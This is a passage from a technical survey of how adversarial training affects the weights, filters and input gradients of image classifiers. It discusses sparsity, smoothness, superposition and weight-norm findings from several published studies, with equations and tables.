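$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

An ℓ∞ budget again gives an ℓ1 penalty (p = ∞, q = 1) and an ℓ2 budget gives an ℓ2 penalty, but both penalties now apply to the input gradient. The approximation gets worse as ε grows and as the function becomes more curved.

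Wei and colleagues use this expansion to explain why the filter averages they plotted differ between standard and robust networks. When both kinds of training start from the same weights, adversarial training adds a term to each update, proportional to ε and to the derivative of the gradient penalty with respect to the weights. This is a good reason to expect some difference, but not to expect the robust weights to be more concentrated, because the sign and size of the extra term depend on the rest of the network.

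A network with dense weights can have a sparse gradient. Suppose two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is half their sum. All six weights are non-zero, but the output is just x₁, so its gradient is (1, 0). Sparse weights can also produce a dense gradient. If 100 hidden units each copy a different one of 100 inputs and the output adds them up, 99% of the first layer's weights are zero, but no entry of the gradient is zero.

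In a ReLU network, the gradient also changes from image to image, because only the units active for that image contribute to it. The network can therefore make its gradient small or sparse by using biases to switch units off, without setting any weights to zero. In a convolutional network, the same kernel slides over the whole image, so zeros in the kernel cannot select the part of a photograph that matters.

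Weight decay partly restores the link. In the six-weight network, rescaling the layers can reduce the sum of squared weights to 2.83, but a single unit whose only input is x₁ computes the same function with a sum of 2. Weight decay therefore discourages first-layer weights that cancel each other out, but much more weakly than a direct ℓ1 penalty would, and it does not make later layers sparse.

Chalasani and colleagues compared how adversarial training and an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights affect the sparsity of attributions, which assign to each input its share of the output. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies it by the change in each input. The table shows how much the Gini index of these attributions rose relative to a standard model, with the loss of clean accuracy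 in brackets.

| Data and model | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, one layer | 0.07 (1.5%) | 0.06 (2.5%) |
| Spambase, one layer | 0.12 (0.9%) | 0.10 (0.3%) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |

Penalising the weights produces most of the effect in the one-layer models, but less than a seventh of it in the convolutional networks. Sparse weights alone therefore probably don't explain why the convolutional networks' attributions are sparse.

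Goodfellow and colleagues had found a related mismatch on handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was strong enough to leave the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They argue that the ℓ1 penalty treats every unit as if the attacker could do maximal damage to it separately, when one perturbation usually cannot line up with all the weight vectors at once.

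*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the ℓ1 argument for linear networks and reports that nonlinear robust networks "often learn many weight-sparse layers". The linear derivation does not account for this empirical observation.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

The first-order expansion is only an approximation, and it leaves open what adversarial training finally selects. Lunk and colleagues proved a more precise result in October 2026 for networks with one hidden layer and two classes:

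$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

The training objective combines the ordinary loss, the average amount by which the worst allowed perturbation moves the output towards the wrong class, and weight decay with strength λ.

The theorem concerns a limit in which the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow without bound while ε and λ shrink to zero. They must shrink slowly enough, and the ratio λ/ε must settle at some positive number α. For instance, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) will do, which gives ε = 0.1 for 1,000 examples. Under these conditions, the networks that minimise the objective approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier with two properties. It has the lowest expected loss possible, and among all such classifiers it minimises

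$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data. The other term is the Barron semi-norm, which is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network of this type, whatever its width, that computes f. If the perturbation is bounded in another norm, the gradient term uses the dual of that norm, as in the linear case.

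The theorem thus describes how adversarial training chooses among equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues demonstrate this on points in a plane, where the labels inside a central square are assigned by coin flip. No classifier can exceed 80% accuracy on these data, and any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Standard training drew a very wiggly boundary there. Training against ℓ∞ attacks drew one that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient involved one coordinate at a time. Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a short, simple boundary, but it was roughly diagonal.

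The conditions are restrictive. The data must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the region, so the classes must overlap. The result describes the best possible weights for the objective, which gradient descent may not find. The objective matches the usual min–max form of adversarial training only for special losses, which don't include the cross-entropy loss that practitioners use. There is no similar theory yet for ordinary deep networks.

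For a linear classifier, the quantity in the theorem reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which favours sparse weights. For a ReLU network, the ℓ1 norm applies to the gradient, and the weights enter only through their squares. The theorem therefore supports sparse gradients but implies nothing about how many weights are near zero.

Lunk and colleagues also tested networks much deeper than two layers, training ResNet-18, a common convolutional design with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. As the ℓ∞ budget rose, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient fell and the gradient became sparser, as measured by both thresholded counts and Hoyer's formula. The effect appeared even at small budgets that barely reduced clean accuracy. Published ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, showed the same trend. Most gradient entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

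Two control experiments support the result. Raising weight decay in standard training hardly changed the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient. Training against ℓ2 attacks changed the gradient's size, but its Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly as the attack budget grew. Shrinking the gradient and making it sparser are therefore separate effects, and only training against ℓ∞ attacks made it sparser, as the theory predicts. In a further test with two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training.

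### The frequency argument for smooth kernels

The ℓ1 norm ignores the order of the weights, so the arguments so far do not predict smooth kernels. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect them, based on spatial frequency. They split images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely see. They show eight CIFAR-10 photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. If a network relies on detail that people do not notice, an attacker can change its answer by altering that detail.

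Smooth kernels have low gain at high frequencies, so a network that has learned to ignore fine detail may have smooth kernels. Wang and colleagues do see smoother kernels in an adversarially trained network.

The paper applies this argument only to the first layer, and even there it shows one way to ignore fine detail without proving that training must take it. Later layers could average the detail away, or first-layer kernels could cancel out one another's responses to it. The behaviour of the paper's adversarially trained network is also mixed. The network was largely insensitive to the highest frequencies, but with a much lower cutoff between low and high frequencies, it reacted to high-frequency content that the standard network ignored.

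The norm of the attack budget also matters. On a patch of even brightness c, the flat, spike and checkerboard kernels from the previous section respond with 3c, c and c/3. An ℓ2 attacker can change each response by at most ε, so the flat kernel has three times the spike's safety margin and nine times the checkerboard's. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the flat and checkerboard responses by 3ε but the spike's by only ε. Relative to their responses, the flat kernel and the spike are equally safe against this attacker, and both are nine times safer than the checkerboard.

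For signals that vary slowly across the image, both kinds of attack penalise jagged kernels, but only the ℓ2 attack favours a smooth kernel over a sparse one. This calculation supports the frequency argument, but it covers only one kernel and one kind of patch, so it doesn't establish what a whole network will learn.

### Removing features instead of weights

A weight vector can also be simple without having many zeros, if it combines only a few meaningful patterns, each involving many pixels. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study this kind of simplicity in two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that every input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise.

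In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, standard training gives each hidden unit a useful pattern and a small amount of almost every other pattern. They call this addition a dense mixture, and it arises because gradient steps keep adding directions that correlate with the label on average over the data. A normal input contains few patterns, so it overlaps little with the mixture, and accuracy on clean data remains almost perfect. An attacker, however, can push the input directly along the mixture. They prove that robust accuracy after standard training is therefore close to zero, even with unlimited data and weight decay, and that adversarial training removes the mixtures and raises robust accuracy to close to 100%. They also prove that no linear classifier can be meaningfully robust on these data, so the linear case is only a limited guide.

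The theory predicts that adversarial training cleans up each unit's weights but leaves them mostly intact. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li measured the cosine between each unit's weights before and after adversarial training in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-34. They describe this cosine as large for most units, "such as 0.8", whereas the cosine between different units was about 0.2 or less. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from zero to more than 42%.

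If two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, the part of one perpendicular to the other is still 60% of its length, so the change may not be small. We would also expect some similarity because adversarial training started from the standard network's weights. A robust network trained from scratch might have quite different units.

A related idea is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. These directions cannot all be at right angles, just as three directions in a plane cannot, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many of them together so that the small effects add up on one target. This is the same effect as in the example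 of the 100 weak inputs, with the small weights coming from interference.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The network represents more features when each one is active less often, so the amount of superposition can be controlled through the data. Each stored feature has a column of W with a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 is roughly the number of features per dimension. The dot products between columns measure the interference.

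In Gorton and Lewis's experiments, networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training on half clean and half attacked inputs lowered the number of features per dimension and, in the networks they compared in detail, roughly halved the average interference between features. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness also depends on how the features are arranged.

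Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features disappear. Using the same toy network, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. He counted a feature as dropped when its column of W was shorter than 0.01. At all four levels of feature sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard network dropped none at two of those levels.

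In this setting, adversarial training makes the weights sparse. Each dropped feature leaves a column of 20 near-zero weights, so at least 1,400 of the 2,000 weights in W lie within 0.01 of zero. The linear ℓ1 argument does not explain this sparsity, because the budget was ℓ2. But the choice of amplitudes largely ensures the result. The budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for these data, and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could erase or invent any weak feature several times over. Elimadi also found more dropped features after adversarial training when all the features had the same amplitude, which is better evidence that the effect is not specific to this design.

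Each input of the toy network is one feature, so a dropped feature can be read from a column of weights. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and nobody has a list of the features. Gorton and Lewis therefore used a proxy to test real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

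The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. The test examines activations rather than weights. The researchers also had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

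Unlike earlier layers, the last layer of a classifier has known features, because each one corresponds to a class. Each class has one row of weights, and the angles between rows show how much the classes interfere. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They used the last layer's weights alone to predict which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual attacks was 0.89 when the network had to represent the ten classes in two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

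Strong weight decay had a similar effect without such a bottleneck. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions the representation effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the shape of the attacks, not how often they succeed, but they suggest that simpler weights could leave a network more exposed to this kind of attack. Stevinson and colleagues add that two last layers of the same rank can have entirely different interference, and that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these angles to future work, so the evidence that adversarial training reduces interference between weights comes from toy networks.

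## Looking at the filters of individual robust networks

The theory does not establish how adversarial training affects the weights of a real image classifier. One way to find out is to plot the filters of a trained network. Researchers who did this for networks trained on handwritten digits found filters with only one non-zero weight, the fewest a working filter can have. Others, studying networks trained on colour photographs, found kernels whose neighbouring weights had become more similar.

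### Three working filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues inspected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digits with brightness values from 0 to 1. They compared one standard network with two adversarially trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range. A one-step attack cut the standard network's accuracy to 6.4%, while the robust network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

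The first layer has 32 filters, each consisting of one 5×5 kernel because the image has only one channel. The robust networks used just three of these filters, and each of the three had one non-zero weight, so 797 of the layer's 800 weights were zero. A filter like this doesn't combine neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies each pixel x by a constant α, subtracts β through the bias and applies ReLU:

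$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

The result is a threshold, so with α = 1 and β = 0.5, every pixel up to 0.5 gives an output of zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 therefore cannot affect the output at pixels darker than 0.2, which include the black background of a digit. In general, for positive α, the filter removes every allowed perturbation of pixels below β/α − ε. It doesn't protect the white strokes, because the attacker can lower the output at a pixel of 1 from 0.5 to 0.2.

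Two thresholds together can protect both black and white pixels. Suppose one filter uses β = 0.3, another uses β = 0.7, and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and divides by 0.4. Any pixel up to 0.3 then gives 0 and any pixel from 0.7 upwards gives 1, so a purely black or white pixel keeps its exact value under every allowed attack. This construction is only an illustration, and Mądry and colleagues did not report it in the trained network. The grey pixels along the edges of a digit's strokes remain open to attack.

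The bias and the ReLU provide the protection, because the kernel alone lets all detail through, as the spike kernel did in the earlier comparison. A histogram of the weights would show the zeros but not the biases that make the filter useful.

In the second layer, the robust networks' weights were fairly sparse but covered a much wider range of values than the standard network's. Only kernels applied to one of the three active channels mattered. The weights of the output layer were similar in all three networks, and slightly more concentrated in the standard one. The output biases, one for each digit, differed more, and in the robust networks they were far from uniform and followed nearly the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack and that the biases make the network less likely to predict them.

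They also tried to build these features into a network by hand, but the resulting network misclassified every test image under a PGD attack. The features they describe may therefore be only a small part of what makes the trained network robust. They report nothing about the fully connected layer between the second convolutional layer and the output, which has about 3.2 million weights, or 98% of the network's total.

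### Sparse filters depend on the norm of the attack

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained separate networks of the same design on MNIST, each against one kind of attack. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks again had many first-layer filters with a single non-zero weight, while those trained against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks had none. This agrees with the linear theory, in which only an ℓ∞ budget favours sparse weights. Weight decay cannot explain the zeros, because Maini and colleagues did not use it on MNIST.

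They also tested each network with attacks that use only its predictions, not its gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. The pointwise attack resets individual pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 10.

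| Trained against | ℓ2 PGD | Boundary attack (ℓ2) | ℓ1 PGD | Pointwise attack (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 68.8% | 18.2% | 61.8% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 69.2% | 81.4% | 51.1% | 83.3% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 38.7% | 62.1% | 74.6% | 89.1% |

Gradient-free attacks show that the ℓ∞-trained network is not robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, although it seems fairly robust to them when tested only with PGD. This discrepancy means that its gradients are masked.

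Threshold filters are a plausible reason. A black pixel well below the threshold has a gradient of exactly zero, because a small change to it has no effect. If the ℓ∞ budget is too small to push the pixel over the threshold, the protection is real. However, an ℓ1 budget of 10 lets the attacker turn ten black pixels white, which crosses the threshold, but PGD has no gradient to follow at those pixels. The same three weights can therefore provide real robustness to ℓ∞ attacks while only masking the gradient for ℓ1 attacks.

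However, counting these filters is not a reliable way to judge a network. Maini and colleagues also trained networks against all three kinds of attack at once. With one of their methods, changing the size of the ℓ∞ steps during training reduced the number of threshold filters and improved accuracy against the pointwise attack. Two other methods produced nearly the same filters whatever the step size. The paper's main text describes a "strong correlation" between threshold filters and weakness to gradient-free attacks. However, its appendix reports no consistent relation between the number of filters and either performance or masking, and networks with more of them sometimes did better.

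### Smoother kernels on colour photographs

Wang and colleagues plotted first-layer kernels from two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Neighbouring weights more often had the same colour in the robust network. They admit this is hard to see in a 3×3 kernel but say it is clearer in another architecture with 5×5 kernels.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same in a pair of ResNet-20 networks with the same data and budget. They also noticed that each robust filter had similar weights for red, green and blue. Such a filter responds mainly to brightness rather than colour.

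Huang and colleagues checked the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the first-layer weights. The robust network's map had fewer bright spots at high frequencies and more at low ones. But they first flattened each filter into a list of 27 numbers, nine for each colour, and the frequencies in such a list are not those of the image. The vertical edge detector from the first section becomes −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, which repeats every three entries and counts as a fairly high frequency. The same detector turned on its side becomes −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is mostly low-frequency. The map therefore depends on the direction of an edge as well as on the smoothness of the kernel. A two-dimensional transform of each kernel would avoid this.

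Huang and colleagues also divided the size of the constant part of the first layer's output by the size of the part that varies. During training this ratio rose from 1.01 to 2.03 in the standard network and from 1.00 to 6.36 in the robust one. The change is large and consistent with smoother kernels, but the shift β in batch normalisation can also raise the constant part without changing the kernels.

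A network that ignores fine detail is still vulnerable to some attacks. When Huang and colleagues attacked their robust network with PGD, the perturbations were mainly low-frequency. Removing the high frequencies from the attacked images, by keeping only the central 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 frequency grid, raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 46.1%. Most of the successful attacks evidently relied on coarse patterns, which a smooth kernel lets through.

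### Why digits and photographs might differ

Researchers have reported two nearly opposite filter patterns as the effect of adversarial training. One is a single non-zero weight, which copies one pixel, and the other is a smooth patch of weights, which blends a pixel with its neighbours.

The size of the budget may explain part of the difference. Suppose a 5×5 kernel averages its 25 pixels, and a white stroke two pixels wide runs through a black patch. The stroke covers ten pixels, so the average is 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower this average to 0.28 and raise the average of a completely black patch to 0.3, so no threshold on the average can separate a stroke from the background. A filter that copies one pixel avoids this problem, because an attacked stroke pixel is at least 0.7 and an attacked background pixel is at most 0.3. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about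 0.03, the average would be at least 0.38 with the stroke and at most 0.03 without it, so a threshold on the average would still work.

The data matter too. Most pixels in an image of a digit are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold discards little information. In a photograph, every level of brightness carries information, and a threshold at 0.5 would erase all differences within the darker areas. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to be similar, so a smooth kernel preserves much of the signal.

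This account is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the data or only the budget. The networks also differ, since the digit network is shallow with 5×5 kernels and the photograph networks are ResNets with 3×3 kernels.

The network design probably matters, because sparser filters also appear in networks trained on photographs. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, trained small networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST (ℓ∞ budget 0.1), German traffic signs (4/255) and CIFAR-10 (2/255). On all three, the filters looked sparser after adversarial training than after standard training, even though the CIFAR-10 budget was a quarter of the usual one.

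### Sparse filters without adversarial training

The main purpose of Croce and colleagues was to test a penalty called the maximum margin regulariser, or MMR. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. MMR penalises the network when a training image lies close to the edge of its region or close to the decision boundary, where the answer changes:

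$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big)$$

Here d_B is the distance to the edge of the region and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary, which is negative if the answer is wrong. The constants γ_B and γ_D set how large these distances need to be. Training with MMR involves no attacks, yet it produced sparser filters than adversarial training. On MNIST, the second layer was also sparse, unlike in the other robust networks.

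The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, converted here from error rates to accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. "Proven" is the share of images for which a verification method proved that no allowed perturbation changes the network's correct answer. The last row is Wong and Kolter's method, which trains directly on a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | How sparse the filters look | Accuracy under attack | Proven |
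|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Least | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Sparser than standard | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MMR | Among the sparsest | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | Close to adversarial | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | Among the sparsest | 53.4% | 52.0% |

All the robust networks have sparser filters than the standard one, but among them sparsity doesn't predict accuracy under attack. The two networks with the sparsest filters have the highest and the lowest accuracy. Sparsity may matter more for proving robustness. Croce and colleagues think that the sparse second layer on MNIST helped them obtain tight guarantees and verify the network quickly.

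In *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, Shen, Chen and Wang (2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers. After adversarial training, most first-layer weights had moved towards zero, while a few had stayed the same or grown. They call this the Min-Max property and propose that a network with it will be robust, though they accept that a robust network may lack it.

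Shen and colleagues measured the property with a score they call fuzziness. It converts each weight to ρ = 1/(1 + |w|) and averages

$$-\big[\rho\log\rho + (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)\big]$$

over the layer. The score is highest for weights of magnitude 1 and falls as weights approach zero or become very large. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.44 to 0.26 on MNIST and from 0.28 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10. But simply shrinking small weights has the same effect. If every weight in a layer had a magnitude of 0.1, halving them all would lower the score from 0.30 to 0.19, a similar proportion, although no weight would have grown. Fuzziness therefore cannot distinguish the Min-Max property from a change of scale.

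Shen and colleagues then trained networks on clean images with a loss designed to encourage the Min-Max property, adding an ℓ1 penalty on the convolutional weights and subtracting an ℓ2 penalty. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 16.7% to 37.1%. Training with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, which has no term pushing weights away from zero, gave 34.2%, so most of the gain did not require the Min-Max property. All of these networks scored 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

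The MNIST results look better, with 83.7% accuracy under PGD compared with 59.3% for the standard network. But a standard network should do much worse than 59.3% at a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' standard network fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. Shen and colleagues divided the pixel values by 0.3081 before training, so if their budget applies to the rescaled values, it is about 0.09 on the original pixel scale.

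### How pictures of filters can mislead

Most of these findings are visual impressions, which depend on which filters are shown. Mądry and colleagues showed randomly chosen filters from the standard network, but from the second layer of the robust networks they showed the "most interesting ones", meaning those with a larger range of values. They disclose this choice, and it does not affect the count of three active filters, but it means the pictures of the second layer are not a fair sample.

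Colour scales can mislead too. Croce and colleagues scaled each row of filters separately, with white for zero and stronger colour for weights further from it. A single large weight in a row then makes the others look pale. A weight of 0.05 is almost white if the largest weight in its row is 1, but has the strongest colour if the largest is 0.05. These pictures can show that weights are small relative to the largest in their row, but not that they are small in absolute terms.

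The samples are also very small. Wang et al. and Huang et al. each compared only one pair of networks and looked mainly at the first layer. In a ResNet-20, this layer has 432 of the roughly 270,000 weights, and its kernels may not resemble those in other layers.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) went further by measuring smoothness throughout the network. They trained three architectures on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of size up to 3 and compared them with published standard versions. AlexNet's first layer has 11×11 kernels, which are large enough to judge by eye. The robust network's kernels looked much smoother and less varied than the standard network's, and its edge detectors were often black and white instead of colourful. This matches the similarity between colour channels that Huang and colleagues saw.

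Chen and colleagues scored smoothness numerically using total variation, which, like the sum D defined earlier, adds up differences between neighbouring weights. The table gives the mean total variation over convolutional layers and the robust network's accuracy under PGD.

| Design | Standard network | Robust network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | 31.2% |
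| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | 36.1% |

Total variation fell by about 40% in two of the three designs but rose slightly in ResNet-50, the most robust one. Total variation also depends on the scale of the weights, so the two decreases might partly reflect smaller weights rather than smoother kernels.

Adding random noise to images made the first layer's outputs clearly rougher in the standard AlexNet but hardly changed them in the robust one. This is better evidence than a picture of the kernels, because it tests the effect that smooth kernels should have. However, the test used random noise, and an attacker can choose coarse patterns instead.

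Finally, Chen and colleagues examined which patterns individual channels detect by comparing where each channel responds in an image with where people had marked objects, textures and colours. In all three designs, adversarial training produced more channels that detect colours and textures and fewer that detect objects. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors roughly doubled and the number of object detectors fell by a fifth. ResNet-50 also shifted towards simpler patterns even though its kernels were no smoother by total variation, so the shift apparently doesn't require smoother kernels.

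## Weight histograms of matched standard and robust networks

Pictures of filters cover only a small part of a network. Several groups have trained the same architecture with standard and adversarial training and compared all of the weights, or whole layers. Two of these comparisons found fewer weights near zero after adversarial training, and a third found larger weights overall. The sparse digit filters suggest the opposite. Two other comparisons found sparser or more sharply peaked weights. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different quantities, but their findings on rank still conflict.

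### Fewer weights near zero

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) wanted to shrink robust networks by pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. Pruning is easiest when many weights are already tiny, so they first plotted the weights of VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers followed by an output layer. They trained full, half and quarter-size versions on CIFAR-10, both normally and adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At each size, the adversarially trained network had fewer weights at zero than the standard one.

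They connect this to capacity, because robust networks need to be larger. Their smallest network for handwritten digits reached 98.3% accuracy after standard training but only 11.4% after adversarial training, little better than guessing. With four times as many filters, the adversarially trained network reached 98.2% on clean digits and 91.4% under attack. Perhaps a robust network has more to learn and so uses more of its weights.

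However, the VGG-16 histograms pool weights from the whole network, so they mainly show the last six convolutional layers, which hold 88% of the weights. They show little about the early layers, where other researchers saw sparse filters. This VGG-16 also uses batch normalisation, which makes the width of its histogram arbitrary.

In *Sparsity Meets Robustness*, Dinh, Bertozzi and colleagues (2020) trained a small ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with either standard or adversarial training, starting both versions from PyTorch's default random weights. After standard training, 8.66% of the weights were smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, compared with 3.64% after adversarial training. These are averages over ten runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to a lucky starting point. Dinh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "dramatically reduces the sparsity" of the weights.

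By default, PyTorch draws each initial convolutional weight uniformly from the range ±1/√m, where m is the number of weights in one filter. In ResNet20's largest layers, m is 576, so the range is ±0.042 and 2.4% of the weights start within 0.001 of zero. For the whole network, the share is about 2.1%. Both kinds of training therefore increased the number of weights this close to zero, standard training about fourfold and adversarial training by a factor of 1.7.

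### Could a change of scale explain the ResNet20 result?

Suppose the two histograms have the same shape, but the robust one is c times wider. The threshold τ of 0.001 is small compared with a typical weight, so the histogram is almost flat between −τ and τ. If p(0) is its height at zero, the near-zero share is

$$Z_\tau \approx 2\tau\,p(0)$$

Widening the histogram by a factor of c divides its height near zero, and therefore the share of weights there, by c. The ResNet20 figures require c = 8.66/3.64, or about 2.4. If the weights follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.0092 in the standard network and 0.0219 in the robust one. Neither value is unusual, since the weights in the largest layers are initialized with a standard deviation of 0.024.

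Training could also plausibly produce such a difference. In a layer with batch normalisation, gradient steps lengthen a filter's weight vector and weight decay shortens it, as explained earlier. With plain gradient descent, the two effects balance when

$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and G is the size the gradient would have if the filter had length 1. With the same η and λ, making the weights 2.4 times longer takes gradients about 5.7 times larger. Adversarial training may well provide them. A standard network fits its training images closely and its gradients become small, while a small robust network keeps making mistakes on attacked images. Dinh and colleagues' robust ResNet20 classified only 47% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack.

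This estimate is rough, because every cut in the learning rate shifts the balance, and training may end before reaching it. If the estimate is right, the wider histogram mainly reflects how hard the training task was. A standard network trained on images with many wrong labels might also have a wider histogram, without being robust.

The same two percentages could also arise from a real difference in sparsity. If both networks had a standard deviation of 0.0219, but 5.2% of the standard network's weights had shrunk to practically zero, the near-zero shares would again be 8.66% and 3.64%. Repeating the count on the standard network with the threshold doubled to 0.002 would help distinguish the two explanations. The share should rise to about 17% if the weights follow a plain bell curve, but only to about 12% if 5.2% of them are practically zero.

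A change of scale is therefore enough to produce the ResNet20 result, but the two published percentages cannot show whether it did.

### Larger weight norms

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 88 networks of the VGG family, from VGG-11 to VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They measured the size of each network's weights by multiplying the Frobenius norms of its layers. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The product was consistently larger after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

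Stronger weight decay narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The smallest value that Xiao and colleagues report for a robust network is 6.01 × 10¹², at eight times their usual weight decay, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. These values are products of the layers' norms, so small differences per layer compound. In a network with 11 to 19 layers, the product would be 3.2 times as large if each layer's norm were only 6% to 11% larger.

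They use the norms to explain the robust generalisation gap, which is the error on attacked test images minus the error on attacked training images. Their theorem limits this gap through a quantity called adversarial Rademacher complexity. It measures how closely the worst-case losses of a class of networks can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. A class that can match random patterns can also memorise its training data. For fully connected networks, the complexity is at most a constant times

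$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\,\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where B limits the size of the images, h is the width of the network, l is the number of layers, M_j limits the norm of layer j and n is the number of training images.

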